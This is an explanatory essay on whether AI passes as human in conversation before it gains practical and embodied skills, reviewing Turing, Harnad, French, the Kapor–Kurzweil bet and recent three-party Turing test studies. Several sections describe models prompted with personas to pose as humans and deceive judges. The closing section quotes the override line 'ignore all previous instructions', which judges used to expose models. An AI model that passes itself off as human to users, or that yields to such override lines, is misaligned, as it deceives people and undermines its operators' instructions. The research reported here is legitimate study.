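# Does AI pass as human in conversation before it matches humans at practical and physical tasks?

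## What is being put in order, and what counts as arriving?

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have pursued two kinds of ability: conversational ability, such as passing for a person in a text chat with strangers, and practical ability, such as what a machine would need to feed itself by hunting. The order in which these arrive affects how far progress in conversation can be taken as a sign of progress in action. Whether conversation comes first depends on exactly which abilities are compared and how well a machine must perform before one counts as having arrived.

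The best-known test of machine conversation separates talk from action. The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed it in his 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game of typed questions and answers. Turing thought it an advantage that the game drew "a fairly sharp line" between a person's physical and intellectual capacities. Players may boast about their strength or heroism, but the interrogator "cannot demand practical demonstrations". A machine could therefore describe a deer hunt convincingly and win the game without being able to hunt.

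### The abilities

Imitation in text is a machine's ability to pass for a person when it exchanges messages with human judges. This differs from being clever or useful. A program that answers every question instantly and correctly may do badly at it, because people are slow and make mistakes. In Turing's sample dialogue, the answer to an addition problem comes after a pause of about 30 seconds and is wrong by 100.

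Practical competence is the ability to complete varied real tasks to a useful standard, with or without a body. Practical work at a computer, such as repairing a program or reconciling a set of accounts, needs no body. The machine acts through commands, clicks and keystrokes, and it succeeds if, for example, the repaired program runs, even if nobody believes that a person did the work.

Embodied competence is the ability to perceive, move and handle things in unfamiliar physical settings as well as an ordinary person. This definition excludes robots that have a physical skill but use it only in a fixed setting, such as an arm that folds towels on one bench or a factory robot that repeats the same weld all day. Hunting is a useful hard case because it combines many physical skills in places that nobody has prepared for a machine.

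AI may acquire each of these abilities in parts rather than all at once. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, uses the word "jagged" for systems that excel on difficult benchmarks but fail at some basic tasks. A system can be much better than most people at one kind of computer work and worse than them at another that looks easier.

### How a Turing test works

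Turing's game had three human players. An interrogator in a separate room exchanged typed messages with a man and a woman and tried to work out which was which, while the man tried to mislead the interrogator. A machine then took the man's part, and Turing asked whether the interrogator would guess wrong as often as before. In modern versions, a judge exchanges text with a hidden machine and must tell it from a human. These versions differ in whom the judge talks to, for how long, and how hard the judge tries.

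In the two-party form, the judge talks to a single hidden partner and decides whether that partner is a person. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, gave each judge one five-minute conversation in a window that looked like an ordinary messaging app, then asked for a verdict, a confidence level and a reason. The partner was a person, one of two language models, or ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. They included ELIZA to measure credulity, because if judges took even ELIZA for a person, their verdicts on the newer systems would mean little. A persona prompt instructed the language models to play a young person who used slang, made spelling errors and did not take the game very seriously. The software also delayed each reply according to its length, because an instant paragraph would have revealed that the partner was a machine.

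The three-party form is closer to Turing's design. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* describes one such study, in which the judge uses a split screen to question two partners at once, knowing that one is a human and the other an AI. After five minutes, or 15 in a separate replication, the judge decides which one is the human. The win rate is the share of games in which the judge picks the AI as the human, and 50% is chance. In the two-party form, a suspicious judge can call every partner a machine, including the real people. The three-party form prevents this because the judge must choose one partner as the human.

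An adversarial Turing test is long, and its judges know how AI systems tend to fail and are told to try hard to expose the machine. Metaculus, a forecasting website, describes a two-hour version in which participants may send images and audio files as well as text, and judges ask difficult questions designed to favour the human participants. An older set of strict rules comes from the inventor Ray Kurzweil's bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer will pass by 2029. Under the rules in *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002), three judges each interview one computer and three people for two hours apiece, 24 hours in all. The computer must convince at least two of the judges that it is human. The judges also rank the four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the three people.

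Length matters because a short chat gives a judge little to work with. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) criticizes two-minute exchanges of four or five messages per person as too brief to expose failures of long-term coherence or abstract reasoning. The judge matters as much as the length. In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) distinguish two reasons a judge might fail to tell machine from human. The machine's text may contain no usable trace of its origin, so that no judge could do better than chance, or it may contain traces that this judge misses but a better judge, possibly another AI system, would catch. A pass therefore depends on both the machine and the judges, and the same machine may fail next year with judges who have learned what to look for.

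### Language models and robot models

A language model is a neural network, a large web of simple connected units, that developers train on a large amount of text to predict what comes next. An algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections when a prediction is wrong. This first stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and produces a "base model" with broad knowledge. In the second stage, post-training, developers show the model examples of the behaviour they want and use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. The reward can come from human preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code works. The trained model produces text, a small piece at a time. To let it do practical work at a computer, developers add software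 that carries out the commands the model writes and feeds the results back to it.

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. Developers usually start with a vision-language model, a network already trained on images and text from the web, and train it further on records of robots at work. Most of this further training is supervised learning on matched images, instructions and actions, according to the review *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025). These records come mainly from teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot remotely while a computer stores the camera images and the robot's movements. Developers now add video of people at work, simulations and the robot's own attempts, including failed ones.

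Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, write the model as π(Aₜ | oₜ). The observation oₜ combines the camera images, the instruction and readings from the robot's body, such as its joint angles and gripper opening. The output Aₜ is an "action chunk", a short sequence of future movements that the robot carries out before the model runs again. The robot needs chunks because a large model may run only a few times a second, while the robot needs tens or hundreds of commands a second. RT-2, the first model of this type, output movements as text symbols, the way a language model outputs words. Many later models have a separate component that generates smooth, continuous motion.

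The boundary between the two kinds of model is not sharp. Kadam and Parsa mention Google's Gemini 4 Argon (October 2026), a general model that controls robot arms by planning the task, then writing and running control code. So a robot can depend on a model whose direct output is text.

### Chronology, dependence and prediction

"Does AI pass as human before it matches humans at practical tasks?" can be a question about which ability came first. Anyone who has defined the terms and set a pass mark can answer that from the historical record.

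Dependence, meaning that one ability requires the other, is a separate question from order, and dates alone rarely settle it. Conversation might come before housework because housework needs it, or simply because more people worked on it or the materials were cheaper. Finding one ability without the other is more informative than knowing which came first. If a machine without a body passes as a person, then passing does not require a body, even if a body would have helped. Wolves hunt without holding conversations, so hunting as such does not require language. In a looser kind of dependence, builders of one ability borrow from the other because that is their easiest route. Vision-language-action models, for example, start from networks that have already learned from text and images. This may help explain the timing of recent robots, but it does not show that robots had to be built this way.

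Forecasters want to know whether the arrival of one ability helps predict when the next will come. Some use conversation for this purpose. For example, Metaculus, which hosts the question *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022), also asks how many years will separate a Turing test pass from the development of artificial general intelligence. A forecaster can answer without believing that either achievement causes the other, as long as the first date carries some information about the second. But knowing the order of two abilities is not enough to predict the time between them. Conversation could come before housework in every plausible history, by two years in some and by fifty in others. The difficulty of a task for people is not enough either, since perception and movement can be harder for computers than checkers, an observation known as Moravec's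 paradox.

The rules for these contests differ on whether conversation alone is enough to show general intelligence. Kurzweil holds that a computer has demonstrated human-level intelligence if judges cannot reliably tell it from a human by text alone. The Metaculus criteria for a general AI system include an adversarial Turing test but list general robotic capabilities as a separate condition, so a system that conversed perfectly but could not control a robot would not qualify.

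### Four thresholds for arriving

The lowest threshold is one demonstration. Metaculus accepts a single well-designed adversarial test for the conversational part of its question, though two hours of hostile questioning make that test hard to pass. A single short chat or film of a robot proves much less, because the maker can choose which attempt to show. A robot that succeeds in only 5% of independent attempts has about a 92% chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) of succeeding at least once in 50 tries.

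A stated average success rate removes that kind of selection if someone counts every attempt, but writers disagree about where to set the rate. Turing expected that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes, and later writers turned this into a pass mark of 30% deception. Jones and Bergen call that figure arbitrary and doubt that Turing meant it as a definition of success. They prefer 50%, where judges do no better than chance, but only if the same experiment shows that judges can detect ELIZA. Otherwise a chance result might mean that the judges were guessing or that the experiment was too small.

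Parity with an ordinary person is a third standard. In the two-party test, it means that judges accept the machine as human as often as they accept real people, which may not be 50% of the time. If they accept real people 70% of the time, for example, a machine they accept 50% of the time has reached chance but not parity. In the three-party test, parity is 50%, because the judge chooses between the machine and a person. For physical work, testing parity means giving a robot and a person the same job and comparing the quality of their work and the time they take.

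The most demanding threshold is reliability in unfamiliar settings. A conversational system would have to pass with new judges who know its weaknesses and have hours to expose them, and a household robot would have to work in homes absent from its training data, with other people's furniture and clutter. Kadam and Parsa advise developers not to rely on one popular simulated benchmark, where high scores can hide brittleness, and to add tests that deliberately change the scene. Reliability is even harder to achieve on long jobs. If a robot completes each step of a chore 98% of the time and cannot recover from a failed step, it will finish a 30-step chore only about 55% of the time.

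An imaginary chatbot and an imaginary laundry robot show how much hangs on the choice. The years in the table are invented.

| Threshold | Chatbot | Laundry robot | Which comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| One demonstration | Year 1: one stranger takes it for a person | Year 4: it folds one basket of clothes on film | Chatbot |
| Stated average success rate | Year 10: it deceives 30% of judges in five-minute chats | Year 7: it folds 90% of garments properly in the room where it trained | Robot |
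| Parity with an ordinary person | Year 12: judges pick it in half of three-party games | Year 15: it is as quick and careful as a person in that room | Chatbot |
| Reliability in unfamiliar settings | Year 20: it withstands two hours with informed judges | Year 18: it does the laundry in homes it has never entered | Robot |

The order changes from row to row, even though each machine's history stays the same. The second row is the least trustworthy because there is no reason to treat 30% of judges as equivalent to 90% of garments. If the threshold were 99% of garments, the robot's date might be later than the chatbot's. Parity at least compares both machines with an ordinary person, though the result still depends on which judges and which room are chosen.

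Comparing milestones from different rows distorts the picture most. Comparing the filmed basket of laundry in year 4 with the two-hour conversation test in year 20 makes laundry appear to come first by sixteen years, while comparing the one deceived stranger in year 1 with laundry in unfamiliar homes in year 18 makes conversation appear to come first by seventeen.

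## Why did many expect that a machine would need a body to pass as a person?

Turing had doubts about machine conversation two years before he proposed his test. In "Intelligent Machinery", a 1948 report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory, he considered building a thinking machine by replacing the parts of a man one by one, with television cameras for eyes, microphones for ears, and wheels and motors for limbs. To find things out for itself, the machine would have to roam the countryside. Turing thought this was probably the "sure" way to succeed, but rejected it as "too slow and impracticable". The machine would be enormous and a danger to the public, and it would still have no contact with food, sex or sport.

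Turing proposed starting with a "brain" that had almost no body, at most organs of sight, speech and hearing. He would try it on games such as chess, the learning of languages, translation, cryptography and mathematics. He thought games and cryptography suited it best because they need little contact with the outside world. A chess machine only has to see the board and announce its moves. He wrote that learning languages would be the most impressive of these activities because it is the most human, but he doubted it was feasible because it depended too much on "sense organs and locomotion".

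Turing was right that machines would master chess before conversation. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, when no program could keep up an ordinary conversation for long. But he was wrong that learning language would require locomotion, since language models learned to write fluently without moving.

By 1950 Turing was less worried about the body. He suggested building a simple "child machine" and educating it, and he did not think it mattered much if the machine had no legs or eyes. His example was Helen Keller, the American writer who lost her sight and hearing in infancy. He argued that her case showed education is possible as long as teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions. But her case only partly supports his point, because Keller could touch, smell and walk, and her teacher taught her her first words by spelling them into her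 hand while she felt the things they named.

Turing also considered sight when he estimated how much memory a machine would need for the imitation game. He put the brain's capacity at between 10¹⁰ and 10¹⁵ binary digits and guessed that most of what it used held visual impressions. He thought a machine should be able to play well with 10⁹, "at any rate against a blind man". Against a sighted person, it might have to know much more about how things look.

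Turing ends his 1950 paper by suggesting two ways to start. Researchers could begin with an abstract activity such as chess, or they could give a machine "the best sense organs that money can buy" and teach it English as one teaches a child, by pointing at things and naming them. He did not know which was right and thought they should try both. Language models learned English by a method he did not list, predicting text, without anyone pointing things out to them.

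### Harnad's pen-pal

In *Other Bodies, Other Minds*, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad (1991) proposed the Total Turing Test, in which a machine must do everything that people can do in the world of objects and people, so well that people cannot tell the difference. The candidate therefore has to be a robot. Harnad also wrote that a machine might need full robotic capacities, including some that the judge never sees in use, to pass even the ordinary typed test.

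Harnad (1994), in *Does Mind Piggyback on Robotic and Symbolic Capacity?*, restated the typed test as a lifelong correspondence with a pen-pal. This ruled out tricks that work only because a party game is short or the judges are gullible. His argument then runs as follows:

1. A pen-pal must be able to discuss anything that people write to each other about, including things they enclose with their letters.
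2. A system that only manipulates symbols can connect its words only to other words.
3. To connect words to things, a system must be able to recognise and handle the things.
4. So a pure symbol system would fail the lifelong test, and a machine that passed would need robotic capacities.

Harnad (2001), in *Minds, Machines and Turing*, imagined enclosing a photograph in a letter to a computer pen-pal and asking for a comment on the blue object in it, or enclosing the object itself. A computer without sensors could not comment on either. He compared a pure symbol system to someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. A learner who looks up "ban-ma" finds the Chinese for "striped horse", which doesn't help someone who doesn't already know the words for stripes and horses. Harnad calls this the symbol grounding problem, the problem of how words get connected to the things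 they refer to.

He also observed that many species have evolved to perceive and act without language, but he knew of none that had language without those abilities. In 1991 he found it hard to imagine a machine chatting coherently about the world "till doomsday" with only "hearsay" to go on.

Language models talk coherently about objects they have never encountered, and in Jones and Bergen's experiment judges could not reliably tell GPT-4 from a person in five-minute conversations. This counts against the assumption that a system whose words connect only to other words will quickly give itself away. The order in which abilities evolved does not support that assumption. Animals had to find food before any of them could talk, whereas engineers supply a language model's electricity and it can learn from the enormous amount of text people have already written.

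The photograph is a weaker example than it looked in 2001. A network trained on images and text can comment on a blue object in a photograph although it has no hands or legs. It receives the picture as a list of numbers recorded by somebody else's camera. Harnad could answer that a camera is a sense organ, and he did write that a computer with sensors attached is no longer just a computer. But a camera gives the network only a kind of sight, which is far short of the full robotic capacities he had in mind. A chat program still could not examine a real object sent by post, because it cannot open a parcel, but Turing's rules do not allow parcels. The parcel example shows that people can do more than write letters, but not that writing letters depends on those other abilities.

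Short tests don't count against Harnad's conclusion, because he had ruled them out in advance. In 2001 he wrote that fooling 70% of people once is scientifically meaningless, and that a successful machine must be able to keep up the correspondence for a lifetime if necessary.

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined himself following a rulebook for answering messages in Chinese. His replies would be indistinguishable from a Chinese speaker's, yet he would not understand a word. Harnad concluded from this that either no program alone could pass the lifelong test or a program that passed would have no mind. If a program did pass, he could still claim that it had no mind. No transcript could refute that claim, because a transcript records only the program's performance, not whether it understands.

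### French's questions

Robert French, also a cognitive scientist, thought that Harnad's harder test was unnecessary because the typed test could already detect a missing body. French (2000), in *Peeking behind the screen*, argued that no computer could pass a rigorous typed test unless it had experienced the world as people do. His reasoning has these steps:

1. People answer some questions from a vast and mostly unconscious network of associations, which they build up over a lifetime in a human body and a human culture.
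2. A judge can find out in advance how people typically answer such questions.
3. A machine that has not lived such a life cannot reproduce the pattern across a long list of new questions.
4. So a judge with a long enough list will always find the machine out.

French called these questions "subcognitive". In one, the judge asks the candidates to rate "Flugly", from 1 to 10, as a name for a glamorous Hollywood actress, then for a child's teddy bear. Most people would find it awful for the actress and fine for the bear, without being able to state a rule. Other questions are about dry leaves as hiding places, banana splits as medicine, or the smell of a hospital corridor. Before the test, the judge gives the whole list to a large random sample of people from the same population as the human candidate and records the spread of answers. During the test, she gives the list to both candidates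 and identifies as human the one whose answers are statistically closest to the sample's.

French also proposed questions about the body itself. If you press your palms together and fold down only your two middle fingers so that their knuckles touch, you cannot separate your ring fingers. Someone with hands can discover this by trying it, while someone without them would need a detailed theory of the muscles. French also asked people what a mouthful of Coca-Cola feels like, and everyone chose a foot waking up after being asleep over a slap, a cup of cold water on the head or a mouthful of cold soup. He even proposed having each candidate put its nose to a mark on the screen while the judge flashed letters where a person's blind spot would be, so that a human would miss them.

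French accepted that his judge would also reject intelligent people from other cultures, and people with disabilities whose experience differed from the sample's. He concluded that the Turing test is a poor test of intelligence in general. He compared it to certifying people as strong only if they can lift a 5,000-pound rock, a test that is sound but useless because nobody will ever pass.

The weak step in French's argument is the claim that only a life like ours could produce the answers. He pointed out that no programmer could write them all in and that no dictionary mentions children hiding in piles of leaves, but stories and memoirs do mention it. In 2001 the computer scientist Peter Turney replied with a program that answered a sample of French's rating questions, using statistics from a search engine that indexed about 350 million web pages. The program had no body and no pre-written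 answers. Language models take the same idea much further, because training on text gives them associations between words that nobody has listed. French's finger and cola questions are also no longer much use, because his paper gives the answers, so a judge would have to invent new questions.

His scoring rule also has a flaw that matters more now than it did in 2000. If "closest" means closest to the average answer, a machine that has learned the average can beat a real person, who has quirks. Suppose people's ratings usually differ from the average by two points and the machine's differ by only one. The judge will pick the machine unless she checks whether a candidate is too typical as well as too strange.

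Success in short tests weakens the general idea that a machine without human experience will be obvious to anyone who talks to it. It does not refute French's conclusion about rigorous tests, because a five-minute chat leaves no time for a long questionnaire and the judges do not have survey data.

French also thought that typed symbols are enough to test an intelligent machine but not to build one, because a system made of symbols alone could not reproduce the countless small associations behind a joke or a slip of the tongue. Language models are only partly a counterexample. They are trained on symbols, but the trained network works through the strengths of a very large number of connections, which is closer to the associative network French described than to the explicit rules he criticised.

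### The bet between Kapor and Kurzweil

The same disagreement has money on it. Kapor and Kurzweil (2002), in *Bet 1*, staked $20,000 on whether a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029, with the winnings going to a charity. Kapor bet that none will. His essay, *Why I Think I Will Win*, covers emotion and consciousness as well as the body, but its most testable part concerns what a machine can learn from books:

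1. A judge may ask about anything in human experience, including how things look, smell and feel.
2. Most knowledge of this kind is tacit, which means that people use it but cannot fully put it into words.
3. What people never put into words is not in books.
4. So a machine that learns by reading will lack this knowledge, and a smart judge who is determined to expose it will succeed.

Kapor thought that people learn mainly from experience and that book learning builds on that experience. He argued that a machine that had scanned a whole library might know many facts, but the gaps in its knowledge would make it as easy to spot as a human savant.

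Kurzweil based his case on trends in hardware and brain science. He estimated that the brain performs about 2 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, from 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each and 200 operations a second per connection. He expected ordinary silicon circuits to reach that capacity before 2020. For the software, he expected scientists to work out the brain's methods region by region, perhaps using scanners the size of blood cells that would travel through its capillaries. Engineers would then build a machine on the same principles and educate it. Once it had mastered basic language, it could read all human literature and millions of websites at electronic speed.

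Kurzweil agreed that a machine needs some means of interacting with the world, but he thought that a virtual body would do just as well and that a body is easier to imitate than a brain. In *Response to Mitchell Kapor's "Why I Think I Will Win"*, he repeated that machines would have bodies, both real and virtual. He thought the hardest part would be responding appropriately to human emotion. He and Kapor both expected that a machine able to pass would have a body of some kind, but they disagreed about whether engineers could supply that body and everything else the machine needed by 2029.

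Neither of them described the language models that pass short tests, which have no virtual bodies and were not built by copying the brain region by region. Kurzweil was right that reading on a huge scale would be important, but he expected it to come after the machine had learned to talk, whereas language models learned to talk by reading.

Kapor's argument is weak where it infers that what people cannot say is not in books. English speakers follow many grammar rules that they cannot state, yet language models learned those rules from what English speakers wrote. A large body of text can contain a pattern that none of its writers could describe. The same may be true of much bodily experience. No single writer explains everything about being cold, but thousands mention numb fingers, stamping feet and not wanting to get out of bed.

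A second difficulty comes from the test itself. If some knowledge cannot be put into words, a human candidate cannot show it by text either. A cyclist who can balance but cannot explain how has no advantage at a keyboard over a machine that has never ridden a bicycle. Kapor's argument depends on knowledge that people have not yet written down but could put into words if asked. French's cola question tested such knowledge until he published it. There may be many other such questions, and only a hard test can show whether a language model can answer new ones by generalising from old text.

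The rules of the bet, which Kurzweil wrote in consultation with Kapor, count the three judges' 24 hours of interviews as a single trial. Each session requires at least three trials, or at least 72 hours of questioning. The general rules don't specify whether the computer must pass one trial or all of them. A committee of three settles such details. One member represents each side, and those two choose the third.

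Several of the rules affect the argument about bodies. The interviews use only text messages. The human candidates must be strangers to the judges, and nobody has to tell the truth about their past. A machine may therefore invent a childhood, though Kurzweil noted that keeping a fictional life consistent is difficult and that the human candidates can use their own, which is an advantage. The computer may include any technology except biological neurons, so both a robot with years of physical experience and a program with no body could enter.

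Kurzweil has not treated easier tests as settling his bet with Kapor. When a chatbot called Eugene Goostman was said to have passed a Turing test in 2014, he posted a transcript to show its failings, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), and did not claim the money. Forecasters answering a question from Barnett (2020), *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, have at times given him an 85% chance of winning. Success in five-minute chats has refuted the idea that reading alone can never produce a convincing talker. But Kapor's claim was about a smart judge with hours to spend, so it still depends on the result of the long test.

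### Harnad's answer to language models

Harnad (2024) wrote in *Language Writ Large* that nobody, including him, could honestly deny being surprised by what ChatGPT can do, but he still denied that it understands anything. In a 2023 podcast, according to a listener's report titled *Steven Harnad*, he asked how language models can do so much without understanding language as people do.

His explanation, a set of hunches, is that language at a very large scale contains constraints that help the model. For instance, definitions link words in a dense network, and the structure of a sentence may partly resemble the structure of what it describes. Most importantly, the people who wrote the text had seen and handled the things they wrote about. In *A mortal, brainstorming with two superhuman LLMs* (2026), Harnad told a chatbot more bluntly that language models "cheat" by using crib notes from the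 "Big Gulp" of human writing.

In 1991 Harnad thought that a machine would probably need robotic capacities of its own to converse convincingly. If a model can borrow from the experience of millions of writers, convincing conversation may still require that somebody had a body, but the machine can do without one. This change gives up most of his original argument, which seemed to rule out convincing conversation before physical ability. He has kept his claim about understanding, and the success of chatbots doesn't require him to drop it.

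Harnad has also said what would change his mind. In *Vector Grounding?*, a post on his blog, he wrote that a language model that was also an autonomous robot "would have a shot at it", provided it could recognise and handle the things named by a minimal set of words and approach human robotic ability. He estimates that such a set contains about 1,000 words, which could be used to define all the rest.

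A colleague objected that this could happen from the top down. An existing chatbot could be given a robot body and a system that learns from video how objects behave, and it could then connect the words it already knows to the things it meets. Harnad replied that the learning has to start from the bottom, because a creature has a category to name only after it has learned to treat that kind of thing correctly, such as by eating edible mushrooms and leaving poisonous ones. He wrote that a language model is as useless to a robot as "a bible to a baby" until the robot has learned its first thousand or so categories in this way.

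The claim that a language model is useless to a robot at the start looks doubtful as engineering. Developers of vision-language-action models already work from the top down, roughly as the colleague proposed. They start with a model trained on text and images and then train it to control a robot, which they probably wouldn't do if the earlier training didn't help. Harnad answers that building useful tools is a different project from explaining how people do what they do. He can also point out that no robot built this way has come near passing the Total Turing Test, but neither point supports the claim about engineering.

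Philosophers have also challenged Harnad on understanding. *Understanding AI* (2024) argues that grounding comes in degrees and has functional, social and causal dimensions, so a system can be partly grounded. On this view, language models already understand the language they generate "at least in an elementary sense". *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) goes further and concludes that their understanding is real rather than simulated. Harnad would reply that a word is connected to its referent either through the system's own seeing and handling or through somebody else's. The dispute is over whether a connection through other people's reports can count. People rely on such connections for distant planets and dead emperors, but they also have a stock of words they learned first-hand, and a model trained only on text has none.

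The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as "deeply divided" on whether language models understand what they read and write. More conversation tests are unlikely to end that dispute, since both sides can agree on what a model said and still disagree about whether it understood. In 2020, the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller described a thought experiment in which a lack of understanding would affect performance. A very clever octopus taps an undersea cable, learns the patterns in the messages between two stranded islanders, and begins to impersonate one of them. Bender and Koller expected it to manage small talk but to have nothing useful to say if the other islander wrote that a bear was chasing her and asked how to make a weapon out of some sticks. A language model cannot handle the sticks itself, but it can send her sensible instructions because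 it has read far more than two people's small talk, including a lot about sticks and bears.

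## Can machines pass as human in conversation, and how strict were the tests?

Language models can pass as human in typed conversations of 5 to 15 minutes with ordinary judges. Nobody has yet shown that they can do so for hours with judges who know the models' weaknesses. Some people already thought a program had a mind in the 1960s, when no program could follow a conversation.

### Early programs and contests

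In 1966 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum published ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by finding a keyword in the user's message and turning the message into a question or a stock reply. Weizenbaum described the experiment as a "striking form of Turing's test", according to *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025). Users attributed human qualities to the program although it understood nothing, a tendency researchers now call the ELIZA effect. *The Imitation Game According To Turing* (Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues, 2025) recounts that in 1972 doctors found it hard to tell whether transcripts came from a conversation with a person or with PARRY, a program that imitated paranoia.

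The Loebner Prize, a contest that ran from 1991 to 2019, gave programmers a reason to look for tricks. At first, jurors could question each partner only on a single topic that the partner chose. The winning program in 1991 misled them partly by imitating human typing errors, according to *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on games and machine learning. The organisers later reserved the $100,000 top prize for a version of Harnad's Total Turing Test. Temtsin and colleagues give two reasons for the change. Some chatbots were getting better at the game without showing any capacity for thought, and the organisers believed that a computer needed sensory experience of the world to do well. The first reason weakens the second, because those chatbots were improving without any senses.

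In 2014 the University of Reading announced that the chatbot Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. The organisers used Turing's forecast about five-minute conversations as the pass mark. Goostman's developers presented it as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which may have made judges more forgiving of its mistakes.

Language models did better against much larger groups of judges. In 2023 more than 1.5 million people played an online game called Human or Not, in which they chatted for two minutes and then guessed whether their partner was a person. When the partner was a bot, they guessed right only 60% of the time. In the two-party study by Jones and Bergen, judges took GPT-4 for a person 54% of the time, about what guessing would produce, compared with 67% for real people and 22% for ELIZA.

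### The three-party experiments

Passing as human is harder for a machine when the interrogator can compare it directly with a real person, and the first language models tested this way did badly. Temtsin and colleagues ran 37 three-party games at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand with GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023. Interrogators could talk for as long as they wanted, and all but one identified the machine.

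In March 2025, two months after that result appeared, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen released a preprint with the opposite finding. They published the full version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, in *PNAS* in May 2026. They recruited 126 psychology students at UC San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each person played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human whom a judge questioned. The judge wrote first in each chat, and messages could not exceed 300 characters. Across 1,023 games, the median length was 4.2 minutes and eight messages.

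They tested OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, each with a persona prompt and with a plain one. The persona was an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. In the plain prompt, the model was told that it was in a Turing test and should convince the judge it was human. The prompt also included recent news, the rules of the game and details the human players would know, such as how much the study paid. The weaker comparisons were ELIZA and GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model given only the plain prompt.

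Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with 205 people from Prolific and conversations fixed at 15 minutes. They used GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. The conversations had a median of 22 messages, nearly three times as many as before. The table gives the win rates.

| System | Students, 5 minutes | Prolific, 5 minutes | Both groups, 5 minutes | Prolific, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
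| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% | not tested |
| GPT-5 with persona | not tested | not tested | not tested | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, plain prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% | not tested |
| GPT-4.5, plain prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% | not tested |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% | not tested |

The students were better judges than the Prolific workers, perhaps because they could ask about campus slang and lunch spots. They still picked GPT-4.5 as the human over their fellow students in 69% of games.

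### Why the experiment needed ELIZA

A win rate near 50% can mean that judges tried hard and could not tell the machine from the person, or that they did not try and simply guessed. Judges who guessed would also have picked ELIZA as the human in half of their games. The actual judges picked it in 23%, so most of them could tell a person from a machine when the machine was bad enough.

Some judges probably did guess, but guessing cannot explain GPT-4.5's win rate of 73%, because it pulls every win rate towards 50%. If every vote for ELIZA was a guess, then ELIZA's 23% means that judges guessed in 46% of its games, since guessers pick ELIZA half the time. If they guessed as often with the other systems, then in the remaining 54% of games they must have picked LLaMa about 61% of the time and GPT-4.5 about 93% of the time to produce the overall rates.

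Some judges voted for ELIZA because it did not behave like a modern chatbot, so a vote for ELIZA was not always a sign of gullibility. One judge wrote that "I don't think AI would be so rude", and another chose it for its sarcasm. By 2025 people expected AI to be polite and helpful, and ELIZA was neither. This is nearly the reverse of the ELIZA effect, and it may also be why GPT-4o, a far more capable system, did no better than ELIZA.

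### What a win rate above 50% means

Jones and Bergen argue that a machine wins by matching judges' idea of how people type and avoiding their idea of how AI types. GPT-4.5's 73% therefore does not mean that it was more human than the people it played against. A person who writes carefully and knows a lot may lose to it. They suggest that the human players might have matched GPT-4.5 if told to act like an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang.

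A rate so far above 50% counts against the claim that GPT-4.5 was strictly indistinguishable from a person. The conversations differed in some way, and judges drew the wrong conclusion from the difference. A judge who noticed this could have done better by naming the partner who seemed more human as the machine. Jones and Bergen answer that people also differ in how human they seem to strangers, so one real person could regularly be picked over another. That is a fair reply if the test measures whether a machine can take a person's place unnoticed, but it does not show that the machine's messages were the same as a person's.

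LLaMa's results were closer to 50%, but failing to find a difference between LLaMa and humans doesn't show that there is none. LLaMa won 49 of its 108 games against students. A simple calculation puts the underlying rate anywhere from about 36% to 55%, so LLaMa may have been slightly easier to spot than a student.

Temtsin and colleagues also ran Turing's original game, in which a man tries to pass as a woman, because they think it sets the proper standard. A machine passes if it fools the interrogator as often as men do, so if men succeed in 40% of games, the machine needs only 40%. The 50% mark is therefore stricter than Turing's only if men succeed less than half the time.

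### Questions about bodily experience

French and Kapor expected judges to expose a machine by asking how things look, smell and feel. Judges in the five-minute games asked such questions, among many others. They made small talk in 61% of games, for instance about the other player's day or job, and asked about opinions, emotions, humour or experiences in 50%. Only 12% of games included questions that tested knowledge or reasoning.

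Questions about the weather or human experience were among the least effective. Jones and Bergen point out that people have written a lot about being in love or feeling the wind on their faces, which gives a model plenty to imitate. Judges were most accurate when they typed something strange, such as random letters, or tried to override the model's instructions with a line such as "ignore all previous instructions", but few tried either. Accurate judges also often said they had chosen the partner who didn't know something as the human.

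Judges chose their own questions, so weaker judges may have been more likely to ask about the weather. No judge brought a list of questions like French's, tested in advance on a sample of people. Still, the results count against the expectation that ordinary questions about sensations would quickly expose a machine that had none.

A Finnish experiment from May 2026 supports the same conclusion. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) had 36 judges question a person and ChatGPT 5.2 in Finnish. The researchers expected the judges to tell which was which, because Finnish makes up a small part of the text models learn from and everyday spoken Finnish differs a lot from the written language. At the end, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. In the 14 of 178 question rounds where judges relied on signs of a body or of contact with the physical world,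 they were right no more often than they were wrong.

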